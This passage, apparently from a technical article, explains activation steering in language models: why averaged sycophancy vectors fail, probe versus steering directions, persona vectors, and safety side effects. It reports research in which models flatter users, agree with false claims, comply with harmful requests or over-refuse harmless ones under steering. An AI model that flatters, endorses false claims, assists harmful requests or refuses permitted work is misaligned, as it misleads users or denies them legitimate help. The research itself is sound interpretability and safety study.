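A pooled probe for a split category only has to score high when any one type is present, but a pooled steering vector affects every type at once, including those irrelevant to the answer.

### What averaging two directions does

Suppose a model's tendency to agree with false claims varies along one axis and its tendency to flatter varies along another. The steering vector for agreement is (4, 0) and the one for flattery is (0, 4). A developer who treats both as "sycophancy" averages them and gets (2, 2). An answer that agrees with a false claim but contains no flattery has the activation (4, 0), and subtracting the average gives

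(4, 0) − (2, 2) = (2, −2)

Half the agreement remains, and the flattery entry is now 2 below neutral, which might make the model curt. Doubling the strength gives (0, −4), which removes all the agreement but puts flattery twice as far below neutral.

The average can also fail to change either behavior. If the model agrees whenever the first entry is above 1 and flatters whenever the second is above 1, then moving an answer from (4, 4) to (2, 2) with the average leaves the model doing both. The agreement vector alone would stop the agreement.

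For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the average moves each type by (1 + c)/2 of the intended amount. It also adds an unwanted push at right angles, of size √(1 − c²)/2:

| Cosine between the two types | Share of the intended change | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 22% |

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a similar problem in a real model. Steering for an unrelated trait can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, so the researchers removed the component of each steering vector that caused this. Removing the average of three such components from a new sycophancy vector did not fully restore safety, but removing that vector's own component brought harmful compliance below the baseline. This is consistent with the findings that type-specific truth directions have a small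 advantage over the general one and that agreement and praise can mostly be steered separately.

### Why the best probe is seldom the best steering vector

Even for a single type, the direction that detects it best may steer it poorly, because a trained probe gives little weight to noisy entries. Suppose a behavior shifts an activation by (3, 3), and within each class the standard deviation is 3 for the first entry and 1 for the second. The best probe points along (1, 9) and has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the difference in means. But steering along the probe with a vector of the same length as (3, 3) adds (0.47, 4.22). If the behavior depends on the first entry, this steering barely changes the behavior.

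Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference in means)

Here Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large λ gives the difference in means. The researchers set the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, steering worked best with a direction closer to the difference in means. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference in means by 27 to 56%, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. The difference in means is therefore a sensible starting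 point for steering.

The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in one model, probes were most accurate at layer 27, while steering had the largest effect at layer 20. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Across 24 simple concepts in five models, a measure of how well a concept lined up with the model's output predicted how strongly it could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

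### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil". They are the clearest case of steering on a category that people named, because the process starts from a written description of the trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same procedure for ten personality traits:

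1. A language model turns the description into five pairs of opposing system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide.
2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other half are kept for testing.
3. Another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the researchers kept answers to the trait prompts only if they scored above 50, and answers to the opposite prompts only if they scored below 50.
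4. The persona vector is the mean activation over answers that show the trait minus the mean over answers that suppress it, at the layer where steering works best.

A developer can subtract the vector while the model generates text, or track how far activations lie along it. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward, to reduce how much training builds the trait into the model's weights.

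The description determines which behaviors the vector combines. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reproduces a sycophancy description that covers both praise and agreement, which have nearly unrelated directions in the models tested so far. A vector built from that description is probably an average like the one in the example above.

Steering strongly affects many traits, but not all. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it raised the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8, but at the same strength it raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 12.6. The vectors for nervousness and carelessness also overlapped, with a positive cosine, perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe lapses of attention. A test of outgoingness and compassion found much less leakage. Varying the compassion vector changed agreeableness by about 13 points and extraversion by about 2. But extraversion was already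 about 85 out of 100, and the test did not include nervousness and carelessness.

Steering a personality trait can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the unsteered model complied 25.3% of the time, compared with 29.8% with the vector for inventiveness and 20.5% with the vector for consistency. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) likewise reports that steering toward sycophancy generally raised harmful compliance, while steering toward coordination with other AI systems lowered it.

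Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3 8B toward all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both weakened substantially. All 40 came from the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default. They added both vectors at full strength, so some failures may reflect the size of the combined vector. They did not compare the results with random vectors.

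The largest side effects appeared in preventative steering. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination while adding the hallucination vector:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, without steering | With the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
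| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusal much more than hallucination, while general knowledge and coherence changed little. The fine-tuning data had evidently weakened refusal, and the vector may mostly have counteracted that effect. For sycophancy, the results varied across safety benchmarks. In Qwen2.5 14B, one showed no change, another a small improvement, and a third a rise in unsafe compliance from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, so the lower compliance may have come with more over-refusal.

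### Comparing steering with prompts and fine-tuning

A developer who wants different behavior can often just ask for it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts per test in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model judge rated whether each answer included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

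score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A vector that forces a concept into every answer but makes the model ignore the question therefore gets no credit. The average results were:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | Not tested | 0.615–0.741 |
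| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means and the linear probe were equally good detectors, but the probe steered less than half as well. The direction trained for both tasks did much better than either, so a single direction can steer fairly well if training also optimizes its effect on the output.

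The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, which tend to describe particular words rather than broad behaviors. The ranking may therefore not hold for refusal, which one vector controls well in many models. The features may also have done badly because of their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features with supervision and steered with them nearly as well as with LoRA fine-tuning.

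Feng and colleagues found the opposite ranking for personality traits. Their vectors scored 9.60 out of 10, compared with 8.39 for a simple prompt and 9.61 for fine-tuning. But their judge rated only how strongly the trait appeared, so a response could score well without answering the question. Their prompt was also simpler than the ones in AxBench, which a language model wrote for each concept.

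### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average steering effect can hide many failures. If steering moves 65% of inputs by 2 points in the intended direction and 35% by 2 points in the opposite direction, the average is still +0.6. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many datasets almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the share was 29 to 43%, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes part of this to a model's preference for answering "A" or "B".

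The 2025 study also found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. A split category would make those directions less similar. An experimenter can check for a split by computing the average cosine similarity between these differences, both within each suspected type and between types. High similarity within types and low similarity between them suggests using a separate vector for each type. If similarity is low both within and between types, probably no simple vector will be reliable.

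Adding a whole vector can consistently suppress a concept that the vector detects well. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors when they studied individual attention heads in three models. They identified these vectors without generating text, by checking whether steering lowered the concept's score in later heads. Reversing them improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

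### Steering with several directions

If one vector can't cover a category, a developer could steer with several at once. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to steer refusal. They call a behavior t-dimensional if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off. Control here means being able to produce the behavior by adding the directions and stop it by removing them.

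In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. To study refusal in general, the researchers compared refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless question. Even five directions from that comparison did not reliably control refusal, including when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. In Qwen, removing three or more directions also made the answers less coherent. Refusal in general may have a complex representation, but the failure to control it has two other possible explanations. A model told to refuse everything may keep refusing because it still follows instructions. The directions also came from standard summaries of the activation differences, so a search that optimized for control might find five that work.

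### More refusals without better judgment of harm

A developer who steers toward "harmlessness" usually wants the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Adding one vector to every request can't improve that distinction at the layer where it is added. For any linear score w,

(h + αr̂) · w = h · w + α(r̂ · w)

The last term is the same for every request, so it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. Later layers are nonlinear and could respond differently to the two kinds of request, but the vector itself adds no information about which requests are harmful.

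Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones with alarming words. If the refusal scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, raising every score by one standard deviation gives:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80% | 97% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20% | 56% |
| Correct decisions, with equal numbers of each | 80% | 70% |
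| AUROC of the refusal score | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A benchmark of only harmful requests would show a large improvement, even though the model makes more mistakes overall. Real refusal vectors behave much like this, since directions for quite different kinds of refusal raise both refusal and over-refusal. When Wang and colleagues test adding a direction, they count a coherent refusal of a harmless question as a success. That is reasonable for measuring control over refusal, but a developer who wants the model to judge requests better would count it as an error.

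One alternative is to steer only the inputs that a probe flags. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with a direction for "unknown", which makes a model more likely to say it doesn't know. Steering on every question raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent, but by 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Steering only on flagged questions preserved correct answers, but it met the researchers' criteria in one of three models. It also rarely corrected an error, even when the model could produce the right answer on another attempt.

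### Choosing and testing a steering vector

The following procedure uses a model that agrees with users' false claims as its example:

1. Name the wanted behavior. "Correct the user when a claim is false" specifies what to measure, whereas "be less sycophantic" also covers praise and tone.
2. Build the vector from that type alone, using the difference in means over matched examples. Test several layers and both signs, and choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another.
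3. Measure the related behaviors. Here these are agreement with true claims, praise, accuracy when the user gives no opinion, refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless requests with alarming words. Report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way as well as the average.
4. Repeat the test with several random directions of the same length. A weak random direction may disturb the model less than the real one, so also compare them at strengths that change predictions on neutral text equally.
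5. Give the unsteered model a plain instruction, such as "If the user's claim is false, say so and explain why", and run the same measurements. If the instruction works as well with fewer side effects, the vector is useful mainly where users can talk the model out of its instructions, and the developer should test it on such attempts.
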